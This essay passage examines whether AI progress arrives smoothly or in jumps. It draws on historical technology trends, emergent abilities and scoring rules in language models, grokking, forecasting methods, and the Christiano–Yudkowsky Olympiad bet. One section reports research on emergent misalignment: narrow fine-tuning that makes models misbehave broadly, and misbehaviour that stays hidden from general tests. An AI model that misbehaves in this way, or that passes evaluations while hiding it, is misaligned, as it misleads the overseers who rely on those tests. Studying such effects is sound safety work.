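Nobody knows the ratio. Grace says that many of the jumps turned up where her team wasn't looking for them, which suggests that the ratio is not enormous, and some trends cover such short periods that they may have had other jumps. But the trends also overlap. Four of the ten events are new ways of getting something across the Atlantic, and the 1919 flight counts in two trends because, until 1957, the fastest way to send a passenger across was also the fastest way to send a weapon.

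Grace also reports that, on average, a trend had a large, robust jump in 0.1 per cent of years, and that such jumps made up 14 per cent of all the progress in a trend. Selection inflates both figures. They give a starting estimate of about 1 per cent for the chance that a given technology will jump in the next ten years, and about 14 per cent for the chance that it will reach a particular level by a jump. The second estimate is higher because a jump makes a lot of progress in little time. It is also closer to the question about AI if people expect a great deal of progress within a few years.

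### Christiano's argument that a cruder version comes first

Christiano expects gradual change in AI because a slightly worse version of something is easier to build, so somebody usually builds it first. He adds that a slightly worse version of an extremely capable AI system would affect the world almost as much. If both premises are true, the world will change enormously before the most capable systems arrive. The argument does not depend on counting jumps, but he thinks it has a very good historical record, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

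The first aeroplanes satisfy the first premise but not the second. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 flew at about 30 miles per hour, roughly the record average speed of an ocean liner in 1909. If it could have crossed the Atlantic, it would have been only six years ahead of the trend. But it could fly only a few hundred feet, and the crossing is about 1,600 miles. Aeroplanes became faster for 16 years without affecting the record, because an aeroplane with half the necessary range, though useful for other purposes, could not cross the ocean. When their range reached 1,600 miles, they crossed about four times as fast as the best liner.

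Missiles had a similar threshold. A missile that coasts for most of its flight has to travel at about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic, so the first one to do so was bound to break the transatlantic speed record by a wide margin. Grace points out that someone who followed the progress of rockets could have predicted this. The speed record alone would not have been enough to predict it.

A cruder version may also arrive too soon before the better one to give much warning. In 1986 physicists found the first of a new family of superconductors, materials that lose all electrical resistance when cold enough. It worked at temperatures only modestly above the earlier trend. A year later, a related material worked above 90 kelvin, nearly three times the first one's limit. The cruder version came first, as Christiano would predict, but a year's warning would not have been enough for a government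 that needed five years to prepare.

Other parts of the record favour Christiano. AI Impacts separated features of a product, such as the size of a ship, from measures of how well the product does its main job, such as the cotton a worker can clean in a day. The 16 trends in product features had 4.6 jumps each on average, while the other 22 trends had 0.7. None of the six trends in product performance had a large jump. One would expect this if people search hardest for improvements in what they most want, and so find many small ones. AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* also raises this possibility. But six trends is a small sample. Even if 30 per cent of such trends contained a large jump, a sample of six would include none about 12 per cent of the time.

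### Nuclear weapons

A standard measure of an explosive's strength is the number of kilograms of TNT needed to match one kilogram of it. Between about AD 800 and 1942, the best value rose from 0.5 to 1.85, roughly 0.11 per cent a year. The bomb dropped on Nagasaki in 1945 reached about 4,500. At the old rate, that 2,400-fold increase would have taken about 6,800 years.

The same bomb was no advance in cost, according to AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives*, which compares costs in 2014 dollars.

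| Explosive | Cost per ton of TNT equivalent |
|---|---|
| Ammonium nitrate, 1920 | $5,600 |
| TNT, 1920 | $10,500 |
| Nuclear bomb, 1946, cost of one more | $16,800 |
| Nuclear bomb, 1946, average including development | $111,000 |

AI Impacts considers this evidence weak, partly because the older prices cover only the explosive, not the rest of the bomb. But even if cost changed smoothly, anyone who relied on it to predict the 1940s would have missed that a single aeroplane would become able to destroy a city.

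Nobody built a weak nuclear bomb in the decades before 1945 because hardly anyone knew that such a bomb was possible. According to AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?*, most physicists began to think it plausible only in about 1939. The United States then spent $23 billion in 2018 dollars on developing one. AI differs because researchers have pursued it openly for decades and companies sell each generation of systems while they build the next. These differences make another surprise of exactly this type less likely.

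Yudkowsky's comparison between AI and nuclear weapons relies on a different feature. Grace (2015) explains in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* that the comparison concerns how a single pile of nuclear fuel goes from almost inert to extremely reactive as people add material. Let k be the average number of further fissions that each fission causes. If k is below 1, one fission leads to 1 / (1 − k) fissions in total, the same formula as for Lewis and Laland's chains of learners. The total is 1,000 at k = 0.999, but at k = 1.001 the reaction can keep growing until something stops it. In his 2021 debate with Christiano, Yudkowsky argued that self-improving AI may have a threshold of this kind. He noted that an almost critical pile did exist before the first critical one, but only an hour before.

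AI Impacts attributes the 7,000-year jump mainly to the gap between chemical and nuclear energy, rather than to the chain reaction, so the size of the jump is not evidence for a threshold in AI. Yudkowsky's argument must therefore depend on what is known about self-improvement, and Christiano's reply is strong on this point. He said that the case for expecting a jump from nuclear weapons was strong, and that he would be largely persuaded if the arguments about AI were nearly as strong. Physicists could predict from theory what would happen when a specific quantity, k, passed 1. The equivalent for AI would be knowing how much further improvement each improvement makes possible, and whether that number can pass 1 before people notice it rising.

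### Jumps and changes of pace

Grace noticed that the rate of growth changed sharply at least once in 15 of the 38 trends, and that in 14 of those 15 such a change coincided with a jump. She calls this a quick observation that someone should check. If it is correct, a jump in AI would be a reason to expect faster progress afterwards, rather than a return to the old pace from a higher level.

*Jolting Technologies* (2025) is mainly about changes in the pace of progress. It tracks an overall measure of capability, along with its rate of increase and its acceleration, to detect faster-than-exponential growth. Its framework allows for periods of uneven progress, which may coincide with discontinuous transitions. But the method detects acceleration rather than counting jumps in a sample of technologies, so it doesn't correct or replace AI Impacts' frequencies.

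### Which past cases resemble AI

Every case belongs to many classes, and jumps are more common in some than in others. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing which class to use the reference class problem. The table shows the share of trends with a large jump, robust or not, for several classes within AI Impacts' collection.

| Reference class | Trends with a large jump |
|---|---|
| All the trends studied | 15 of 38 (39%) |
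| Features of products, such as ship size | 11 of 16 (69%) |
| Technical features, such as the energy of a particle accelerator | 3 of 8 (38%) |
| Performance of products, such as cotton cleaned per day | 0 of 6 |
| AI: chess and image recognition | 0 of 2 |

Someone who sees AI as one more technology might use the first row, or the fourth if what matters is how well AI does its job. Someone who sees it as an invention that either works or doesn't would compare it with the telegraph, the transatlantic flight and the atomic bomb. AI Impacts has not calculated a rate for such inventions, and a list of remembered examples would make the selection problem worse, because people forget inventions that worked poorly at first. Jet-propelled cars are an example, since the first of them caused no jump in the land speed record, though two that soon followed were 12 and 13 years ahead of a recent trend.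 If AI is a new kind of mind, the only precedent is human evolution.

The historical record shows that technology has sometimes jumped a century ahead of its trend. It also gives some reason to expect fewer jumps in overall performance than in single features. Deriving a probability for AI from this record requires choosing which quantity to measure and which class of past trends to compare AI with. Bensinger would skip this step and study AI directly, while AI Impacts meant its frequencies only as a baseline, to be adjusted with evidence about AI itself. The choice still affects the result after that adjustment. If one person starts at 2 per cent and another at 40 per cent, and both accept an argument for a jump with a likelihood ratio of 5, they end at 9 per cent and 77 per cent. A random sample of trends, which Grace lists among the things still to examine, would remove the bias towards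 jumps but would not show which trends AI resembles.

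## Sudden jumps in language models

Researchers can look at existing AI systems directly instead of choosing a reference class. Language models, which are neural networks that learn to predict the next piece of a text, suit this well because developers often train a series of them that differ mainly in size. Anyone with access to the series can give every model the same test and see whether scores rise gradually or suddenly with size.

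### Abilities that small models lacked

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability "emergent" if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. The paper mostly measures size by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero while training compute grew by several orders of magnitude, then did far better at about 2 × 10²² operations. Google's LaMDA models showed the same pattern but improved only at about 10²³. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, models with about 10²² operations or fewer did no better than guessing, while those with 3 to 5 × 10²³ did much better.

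Larger models have overcome some failures that seemed to require a new design. GPT-3 did no better than chance on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and its developers suspected that its architecture or training objective was the cause. Google's PaLM later beat chance without the changes GPT-3's developers had suggested. It had 540 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), about three times as many as GPT-3. This is a small reason to doubt Bensinger's expectation that a missing ability will need a new mechanism, though a vocabulary test covers far less than general intelligence.

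A sudden rise in score between two neighbouring models may only reflect a large difference in their training compute. PaLM's improvement on the word test came between a model with 62 billion parameters and the one with 540 billion, which took about ten times the compute, or a little over three doublings. A score that rises by 10 points per doubling would gain about 33 points across that gap.

The thresholds also depend on more than model size. Wei and colleagues list 14 tasks on which the smaller PaLM model beat chance while the largest LaMDA and GPT-3 models, with 137 and 175 billion parameters, did not. Better training data may be one reason. The threshold for the same ability can therefore differ from one series of models to another.

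### The scoring rule

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. Suppose a model gets each digit of a ten-digit answer to a sum right with probability p. If mistakes in different digits are independent, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰.

| Chance that each digit is right | Average number of right digits | Chance that the whole answer is right |
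|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 90% | 9 | 35% |
| 99% | 9.9 | 90% |

If a model gets each digit of a ten-digit answer right with probability p, and its mistakes are independent, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰. Raising p from 50 to 90 per cent adds 35 percentage points to the whole-answer score, and raising it from 90 to 99 per cent adds another 55. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that mistakes are not really independent, but the formula produces curves much like the published ones. These curves are steep but continuous, because p¹⁰ takes every value in between and never rises more than ten times as fast as p.

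Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on GPT-3 models with two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. They kept the models' answers but changed the score to count how many corrections each answer needed. The new score improved smoothly with model size. They also generated many more test questions and found that small models that had seemed incapable got a few answers right. In the example above, a model with 50 per cent accuracy per digit has about a 90 per cent chance of getting every answer wrong in a test of 100 questions, so it would usually seem unable to add.

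Multiple-choice questions have a different threshold. On a question with two options, a model that raises its probability for the correct one from 49 to 51 per cent goes from no marks to full marks. The Brier score, which measures the squared gap between a model's probabilities and the right answer, hardly changes. When Schaeffer and colleagues applied it to tasks where LaMDA's performance had seemed to jump, the jumps disappeared. They knew of no earlier reports of jumps in image-recognition models, but created some by giving credit only when a model classified every image in a set correctly.

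A third result is that over 92 per cent of the emergent abilities researchers had claimed on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, appeared under just two scoring rules, exact match and multiple choice. How much this shows depends on how many of the tests used those two rules in the first place, and the figure doesn't measure how many jumps vanish under another score. Schaeffer and colleagues state that language models may still have real emergent abilities. An article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI nevertheless reported the work under the heading "Artificial General Intelligence Will Be Foreseeable", which is a broader conclusion than rescoring old tests can support.

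Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) reply in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* that people also often care about whole answers, so the score that matters in practice may itself have a threshold. If a job has 20 steps that must all succeed, a model that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time finishes the job 12 per cent of the time, and at 99 per cent per step it finishes 82 per cent of the time. A company might find the first model useless and hand the whole job to the second. If the job is breaking into a computer network, defenders face the same steep rise. They could get earlier warning from accuracy per step, but only if somebody measures it and knows roughly how many steps the attack takes.

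Finer scoring does not remove every threshold. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) measures performance on the exams MMLU and C-Eval with the Brier score and with the probability a model gives to the right option. On both measures, performance stayed flat until the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, fell below a certain level, and then improved. Snell and colleagues found the same on MMLU and on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports several continuous measures changing abruptly at the same time, which a badly chosen score would not explain. The textbook-style account in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still calls the suddenness of emergent abilities contested.

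A threshold of this kind need not be a jump in level. Snell and colleagues describe it with a line that is flat and then turns upwards at a corner:

score = A × max(threshold loss − model's loss, 0) + B

This curve is continuous. The score never changes by more than a set limit per step, and models just past the point where the curve starts to rise have middling ability. But a forecaster who has seen only the flat part has no upward trend to extrapolate, so a continuity assumption can be true and still not help predict the rise.

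### Grokking

A network can also change suddenly during training, without getting any bigger. In "grokking", which Power and colleagues reported in 2022, a network memorises its training examples early but fails on new ones. Much later, it starts getting the new ones right over a fairly short stretch of training.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what happens inside a small network as it learns addition modulo 113, where sums wrap around as hours do on a clock, so 100 + 50 = 37. They trained the network on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon got those right, but it failed on the rest until around the 10,000th pass through the training data. Its accuracy on them then climbed to nearly 100 per cent.

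The finished network treats each number as a rotation around a circle, like a clock hand, and adds two numbers by adding their rotations. For each possible answer c to the sum of a and b, it computes

cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113)

which is greatest, at 1, when c is correct. The network relies on five values of k, namely 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and these act like five hands that turn at different speeds. If all five count equally, their cosines add up to 5 for the correct answer and to about −2 for an answer that is off by one. A single slow hand, with k = 1, would give 1 and 0.998, which are hard to tell apart.

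Nanda and colleagues used this discovery to measure progress towards the final method. One measure keeps only the five frequencies in the network's output and checks how well the network does. Another removes those frequencies and checks how much worse the network does on its training examples. The two measures divide training into three phases.

| Passes through the training data | Inside the network | Performance on new sums |
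|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | It memorises the training examples | Poor |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | The rotation method forms, and the network relies on it more and more | Still poor |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | The memorised answers fade away | Suddenly good |

Most of the progress had therefore happened while the score on new sums was flat. The cause seems to be weight decay, which keeps the network's parameters small during training. The rotation method works with smaller parameters than memorising does, so weight decay gradually moves the network towards it. Without weight decay or something similar, the networks did not grok. With enough training data there was no delay, and performance on old and new sums improved together.

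But finding a smooth quantity afterwards does not show that anyone could have predicted the jump. Nanda and colleagues knew which five frequencies to track because they had already studied the finished network. Somebody watching the 5,000th pass would not have known what to measure, and Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they have no general way to predict when such a transition will come. Wei and colleagues had earlier found the same problem in language models. On six BIG-Bench tasks, small models' loss on the correct answers improved while their scores stayed flat, but this did not reveal the size at which the scores would rise. Soares and Yudkowsky expected people to find smooth curves in hindsight, but doubted that anyone could pick the right one beforehand. Grokking supports Kulveit's claim that in-between systems exist, because the half-trained network is one, but a developer who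 looks only at its answers can't tell it from a network that will never generalise.

### Naming the quantity beforehand

Snell and colleagues tried to predict a threshold using only models that had not reached it. They took models that did no better than chance on a task and fine-tuned them, meaning that they trained them further on examples of that task. Fine-tuned models started to improve at a higher loss, so weaker models could already do the task, and more examples moved the threshold further. The relationship was roughly

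threshold loss = k × (log of the number of examples)^α + C

where k, α and C are numbers fitted to the data. Extending this curve back to the few examples in an ordinary prompt gives a prediction for models without fine-tuning. On four standard tests, the predicted threshold was within 0.1 of the true one on the loss scale. In some cases the method worked with models that had used only a quarter of the compute needed to reach the threshold. That is two doublings of warning, which may be less than a single new generation of models.

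Van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, looked much further ahead by giving models help. They showed a model part of a worked solution, or let a stronger model influence its choice of each word. With enough help, even models that scored zero by themselves got some problems right, and their accuracy rose smoothly with the amount of help. More help had much the same effect as more compute, so both could go into one sum:

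β₁ × log(compute) + β₂ × amount of help + β₃

Accuracy follows an S-shaped curve as this sum increases, with adjustments for its lowest and highest levels. The researchers fit the curve to results from small models given many levels of help, then set the help to zero to predict a large model's accuracy.

They tested the method on Delphi, a series of models trained in the same way at twelve levels of compute. From models trained with at most 10²⁰ operations, they predicted how a model trained with 10²³ would score on GSM8K, a set of mathematics word problems. The larger model solved 25.9 per cent of the problems, within 3 points of their prediction. A standard curve fitted to the same small models without the method gave a prediction 13 points too low. Across several series of models, with two harder tests included, the method reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

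A forecast across a thousandfold increase in compute is a good but incomplete answer to the complaint about hindsight. As with the check on selenium's atomic weight, the test withheld a result that already existed. The researchers also chose the shape of their curve after seeing how the whole series, including the largest model, responded to help, so they may have indirectly fitted it to the result being forecast. The method also needs worked solutions or a stronger model to provide the help, and neither exists for a task that no person or machine has ever managed.

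### How often scores follow a curve

Successful predictions on selected tests do not show how often performance is predictable. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study to see how often performance closely followed a simple curve as the models' loss fell. It did so on 18 tasks (39 per cent). On the other 28 (61 per cent), scores fell as models improved, rose and fell, varied too much to show a clear pattern, had no trend, or rose suddenly. Only the last pattern is a jump, so 61 per cent is not the rate of jumps.

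Some of the irregularity came from the measurements. Lourie and colleagues compared results on ten of the tasks with results from a second study, and three tasks showed different trends in the two studies. On CommonsenseQA, scores rose and fell in one study but followed a clean curve in the other. One difference was that the first study had offered fewer answer options. BoolQ, a test with yes-or-no questions, seemed to have no trend in the second study because that study's models covered too small a range of loss. Lourie and colleagues think better methods may make more tasks predictable.

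Other researchers report more success in predicting test scores. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) finds that accuracy on several popular tests rises predictably with training compute. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) uses data from smaller models in the same families to give 95 per cent prediction intervals for withheld models, including versions of Llama 3 and Qwen 2 with about 70 billion parameters. The intervals are narrow on most tests but wide on two difficult ones, GPQA and MuSR, where performance does not rise cleanly with size. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) uses a neural network to predict a model's later scores from its earlier ones, with an average error of 1.99 per cent on 66 tasks, compared with 3.56 per cent for S-shaped curves.

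The average forecast error may be the wrong measure for safety. If 65 forecasts are off by one point and the 66th is off by 66 points, the average error is still just under 2 points. That average is enough to judge whether models usually improve smoothly, but someone worried about one dangerous ability needs to know whether the forecast for that ability is the one that is off by 66 points.

### The same model trained many times

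Most of these studies train only one or a few models of each size, because large models are expensive to train. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small models hundreds of times, each with a different random seed. The seed determines things such as a network's initial parameters and the order of its training examples. In one experiment, they trained 200 models of each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, one that did well on the longer sums and one that mostly failed. In a similar experiment with counting, performance rose steadily with size for one seed and jumped suddenly for another.

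Suppose, for example, that a successful training run scores 90 and a failed one scores 5. If the success rate at five increasing model sizes is 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 per cent, the average score rises by 17 points at each step, from 13.5 to 81.5. But a developer who trains only one model of each size sees a score of 5 until a run succeeds, then a score of 90, and a larger model after that may score 5 again.

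The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues used a continuous score, the model's largest error on any single piece of the answer. To test larger models without training each from scratch, they took Qwen2.5, a language model with half a billion parameters, and randomised its last attention layer and output layer in 80 different ways. They trained all 80 copies on a mixture of news and MMLU questions. With 5 per cent MMLU questions in the mixture, most copies scored near zero because they did not give a valid choice. With 10 per cent, the copies split into two groups. With more than 20 per cent, all scored around or above 25 per cent, the score expected from guessing. A version with 1.5 billion parameters needed fewer MMLU questions, and at 10 per cent its copies no longer split.

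This helps explain why MMLU scores can rise suddenly. Learning how to answer a multiple-choice question affects every question in the exam at once, whereas the total would tend to rise gradually if a model learned each answer separately.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that both sides of the debate were partly wrong. The average result can change smoothly with size while individual models differ sharply, so a limit on change per step may hold for the average but fail for the models a company builds. The split into two groups can also appear abruptly. In the addition experiment, it appeared when models reached three layers, or a width of two attention heads (units that combine information from different places in the text). The split is a problem for Kulveit because finished models of middling ability are rare when most runs either succeed or fail. To study one, a developer might have to examine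 a model partway through training. However, these are small models, and randomising two parts of a trained model is not the same as training 80 large ones independently.

### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

Kulveit's table also contained a claim about conduct, and tests of arithmetic provide little evidence about conduct. Betley and colleagues (2025) reported in *Emergent Misalignment* that fine-tuning a language model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, can make it misbehave on unrelated questions. Other researchers have since produced the effect in different ways. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning Meta's Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7 per cent.

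Whether this breaks continuity depends on how the change is measured. It is very large relative to the range of subjects in the new training data, but may look smaller when measured inside the model. According to *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), Soligo and colleagues found that different narrow datasets push a model's internal activity in nearly the same direction. They later argued that models learn general misbehaviour more easily than misbehaviour confined to one subject. This resembles Bensinger's point about multiplication, except that one internal change affects many kinds of conduct rather than many problems.

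In the Llama experiment, shifting the misaligned model's internal activity toward honesty reduced the rate of misaligned answers from 40.7 per cent to 24.2 or 20.8 per cent, depending on the technique. The model's conduct could therefore also fall between good and very bad.

The change may still come quickly. Turner and colleagues (2025) caused the same effect by fine-tuning models on bad medical advice and extreme sports recommendations. They reported a sharp transition during fine-tuning, when a change inside the model coincided with a change in its behaviour. Fine-tuning proceeds in many small steps, so a developer who tests the model often enough could catch the transition partway through.

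Frequent testing works only if the tests can detect the misbehaviour. *Knowingly Wrong* also describes work by Dubiński and colleagues, who mixed harmless data into the training or added harmless training afterwards. Their models seemed well behaved on general tests but still misbehaved when a prompt resembled the original training data. A score that stayed flat throughout such training could therefore still miss the misbehaviour. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, report a more hopeful result, that a model's internal activity before narrow fine-tuning could help predict how well it would behave on particular questions afterwards.

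### One family of systems

Grokking and emergent misalignment happen while a single model trains, and the studies of model size compare smaller and larger versions of nearly the same design. These results provide very little evidence about changes of basic architecture, which is where Bensinger expected the discontinuity.

The forecasting methods have the same limit. As *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) explains, most of them need either one family of models at several sizes or scores from many models, and neither is available for a new architecture. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* claims to work on unfamiliar model families and architectures, which would be an important exception. But its network learned from the records of existing language models, and it predicts a new model's later scores from its earlier ones, so somebody has to build the new system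 before the method can be used on it.

How much the results should change people's minds depends on which kind of jump they expected. Suppose, using invented numbers, that someone who thought simply enlarging a language model would often bring unpredictable leaps gave the thousandfold forecast a 20 per cent chance of coming within 3 points. Someone who expected smooth growth gave it 60 per cent. The forecast's success then has a likelihood ratio of 3 in favour of smooth growth. Bensinger did not expect AGI to come from enlarging GPT-3, so he could also have given the forecast 60 per cent, which would make the likelihood ratio for his claim 1.

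To test his claim, researchers would have to use a pattern learned from one kind of system to predict the abilities of the first system of another kind, before anyone trained that system. None of the methods above can do this.

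## Bets and trend lines: Christiano, Yudkowsky and the record to 2026

Between September and November 2021, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about AI progress in a series of online chats. They kept looking for an event to which they assigned very different probabilities, so that the outcome would be evidence about whose view was better. The only clear case they found that would be settled within a few years was whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), and both thought it probably wouldn't.

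### Why they found so few predictions

In MIRI's summary of the debate, Christiano thinks developers already have essentially the technology for AGI, in systems such as GPT-3, and will steadily increase its impact by adding computing power. Yudkowsky thinks nobody yet knows how to build AGI, and that once somebody does, it will quickly become able to save or destroy the world. Their views differ most about the final stage of AI development, when a bet is of little use.

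Christiano's most exact prediction was that world output would double within some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19 per cent a year, compared with 3 or 4 per cent at the time. Yudkowsky expected growth to stay near its usual rate until AI killed everyone, so he could win a bet on this only just before that happened. Christiano suggested a year of 10 per cent growth as an earlier sign. Yudkowsky agreed that such growth, if AI caused it, would fit Christiano's view better, but his own view did not rule it out.

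Bets about income had a similar problem. Christiano expected OpenAI's code-writing model, Codex, to earn little at first and then roughly double its income each year. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if Codex stagnated for five years or leapt ahead in two. He also thought regulation would keep capable systems out of much of the economy, which would make slow economic growth weak evidence of how capable they were.

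He also doubted that anyone knew which quantity to plot. The blogger Scott Alexander's summary of the debate, *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, illustrates this with an AI whose effective IQ triples every year, though people can measure it only vaguely. When its IQ goes from 5 to 15, a minor journal reports some improvement on a test, but when it goes from 66 to 200, the AI transforms society. Anyone who later finds the right scale will see steady growth throughout.

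Christiano's view had an exemption of its own, because he expected smooth progress mainly in fields where many people were already investing. Go was not one of them. By his estimate, Go programs had been gaining about 200 points a year on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results against one another. DeepMind's best program was about 3,200 points above the leading program of five years earlier, which put it

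3,200 / 200 − 5 = 11 years

ahead of the trend. After allowing for extra hardware and inflated ratings, he settled on about ten years, just enough to count as a discontinuity by AI Impacts' definition. He explained the leap by the small amount of work that anyone had put into Go before a large laboratory took it up.

EfficientZero, a program that learns Atari games from about two hours of play, raised the same issue in November 2021. It seemed to need roughly a quarter as much play as its predecessor. Yudkowsky thought this result, if true, falsified Christiano's view as applied to current AI. Christiano replied that earlier programs had brought perhaps fourfold and then twofold improvements in successive years, and that few people had worked on the problem. Yudkowsky answered that the line of research leading to AGI might be just as neglected. Even if they agreed about how neglected fields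 behave, they could still disagree about whether AGI will come from one.

Christiano also objected that Yudkowsky could not support his view much by pointing to isolated surprises, since a forecaster who expects more of them does worse whenever progress is ordinary. Suppose Christiano gives a surprising leap a 10 per cent chance in each of several fields, and Yudkowsky gives it 30 per cent. Each leap favours Yudkowsky by a likelihood ratio of 3, and each ordinary result favours Christiano by 0.9/0.7, or about 1.3. Five ordinary results then outweigh one leap, since (0.9/0.7)⁵ is about 3.5. A list of surprises such as AlphaGo is therefore weak evidence about which forecaster is better unless one also counts the fields where nothing surprising happened.

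### The Olympiad wager

Christiano set out the terms after the debate in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. The main question was whether an AI built before the contest would win gold at the IMO in any year from 2022 to 2025, within the time limits for human contestants. Christiano put the chance at 8 per cent. Yudkowsky had said at least 16 per cent, and Christiano later treated this as exactly 16.

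Christiano gave an AI only a 4 per cent chance of solving the hardest problem at one of those contests. He defined the hardest problem as problem 6, or problem 3 if problem 6 was geometry or if problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics. Yudkowsky gave no probability for an AI solving it. Christiano guessed there was a 20 per cent chance of an AI winning a bronze or silver medal, but said such a medal would not change his views or earn Yudkowsky any credit.

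He was less confident about gold than about the hardest problem because a contestant can sometimes win gold by solving four of the six problems. With four contests to try, an AI might get a set of problems that suited it unusually well.

Christiano and Yudkowsky staked their standing as forecasters. Christiano measured the stakes in bits, where one bit is a likelihood ratio of 2. Yudkowsky would gain log₂(0.16/0.08), or one bit, if an AI won gold. Christiano would gain log₂(0.92/0.84), or about an eighth of a bit, if none did. Christiano would have liked a bet in which Yudkowsky held the more extreme position. They looked for claims that Yudkowsky considered very unlikely, but found no clear disagreement that would resolve in time.

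### What happened in 2025

In July 2025, Google and OpenAI each announced that an experimental language model had solved five of the six International Math Olympiad problems. Willison (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, gives both scores as 35 out of 42, which was just enough for gold. One set of conditions for conceding the wager, listed in the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, required a credible public announcement that an AI built before 15 July 2025 had answered enough questions fully correctly. A later comment under Christiano's post reports that the market resolved to yes, with Christiano confirming.

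The medal came earlier than either man thought likely, but systems of intermediate ability preceded it. Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities*, published shortly before the contest, notes that Google's specialised system AlphaProof had solved four of the six problems in 2024. The best general-purpose language models could solve two of the six problems on the 2025 American olympiad, a similar contest. In May, Google had announced that its Deep Think system had solved a medium-hard problem from the American contest.

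Five of the six problems were also unusually easy for the contest. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) uses difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the American team, who rated the five problems that the models solved from 5 to 25 and the sixth 50. Only one other contest since 2000 had five or more problems rated 25 or below. Neither model solved the sixth, a combinatorics problem that was also the hardest under Christiano's rule. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was already public, solved the problem rated 25 and earned substantial partial credit on two others when it had four attempts.

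Epoch AI concludes that the models had become more reliable but had not shown a new kind of ability. It grants that they might have one, because the contest had no problems between "medium" and "brutal" difficulty and so gave them little chance to show it. The result contains no clear sign of a jump, but for the same reason it does not establish that progress was smooth.

### What the medal is evidence for

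Someone who gave Christiano and Yudkowsky equal weight beforehand can use the two stated probabilities directly:

new odds = 1 × (0.16 / 0.08) = 2

Christiano first wrote that a win for Yudkowsky should double Yudkowsky's weight relative to his own. Starting from even odds, that would raise Yudkowsky's to two to one, or from 50 to 67 per cent. This update is about which man to trust, and it may be too large even for that. A commenter objected that neither man had put much effort into the question. Christiano agreed that it would be reasonable not to update much, and moved the remark to a footnote.

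The inference from there to continuity is even weaker. Christiano wrote beforehand that the bet mostly tested his intuition about a field he had never worked in. There was almost no earlier trend to extrapolate, and investment in automated theorem proving had been low, so a win for Yudkowsky would be little evidence about progress in crowded fields.

Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 20 per cent chance that the gap between 16 and 8 per cent reflects the two views of continuity. Otherwise it reflects guesses about mathematics, and the probability of gold is 12 per cent under both views. The probability of gold is then 0.2 × 16 + 0.8 × 12, or 12.8 per cent, under the view that expects jumps, and 11.2 per cent under the smooth view. The likelihood ratio falls from 2 to 1.14, so a gold moves someone who started at even odds to only 53 per cent confidence in the view that expects jumps.

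The medal says more about speed. Christiano expected it to raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from about 25 to 40 per cent, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 2. (Transformative AI is AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did.)

He also planned to raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30 to perhaps 50 per cent, which multiplies the odds by 2.3. He reasoned that a gold medal would suggest that takeoff depends more on social facts and engineering effort than on the slow, smooth scaling of machine learning. Whether this reason still applies depends on how the models won. Willison, in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, quotes the OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei, who says that the result did not come from a "narrow, task-specific methodology". If Wei is right, a concentrated effort on one neglected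 contest explains the medal less well, and this part of the planned update has less support. The update about speed does not depend on that explanation.

### Three trend lines

A series of test results can show the shape of progress better than a single contest, which gives only one observation. Three such series run into 2026. None existed in 2021, so neither Christiano nor Yudkowsky forecast them, and anyone comparing them with the two views has to work out afterwards what each view implied.

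The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI reports that the best score rose about 90 per cent faster after April 2024 than before, going from roughly 8 points a year to about 15. Its September 2026 update gives a rate of 14 points a year since September 2024. The pace increased with no visible jump in the score itself. Christiano's view fits this steady rise well. He expected progress to accelerate eventually, but nothing he said in 2021 implied a change of pace in 2024 in particular.

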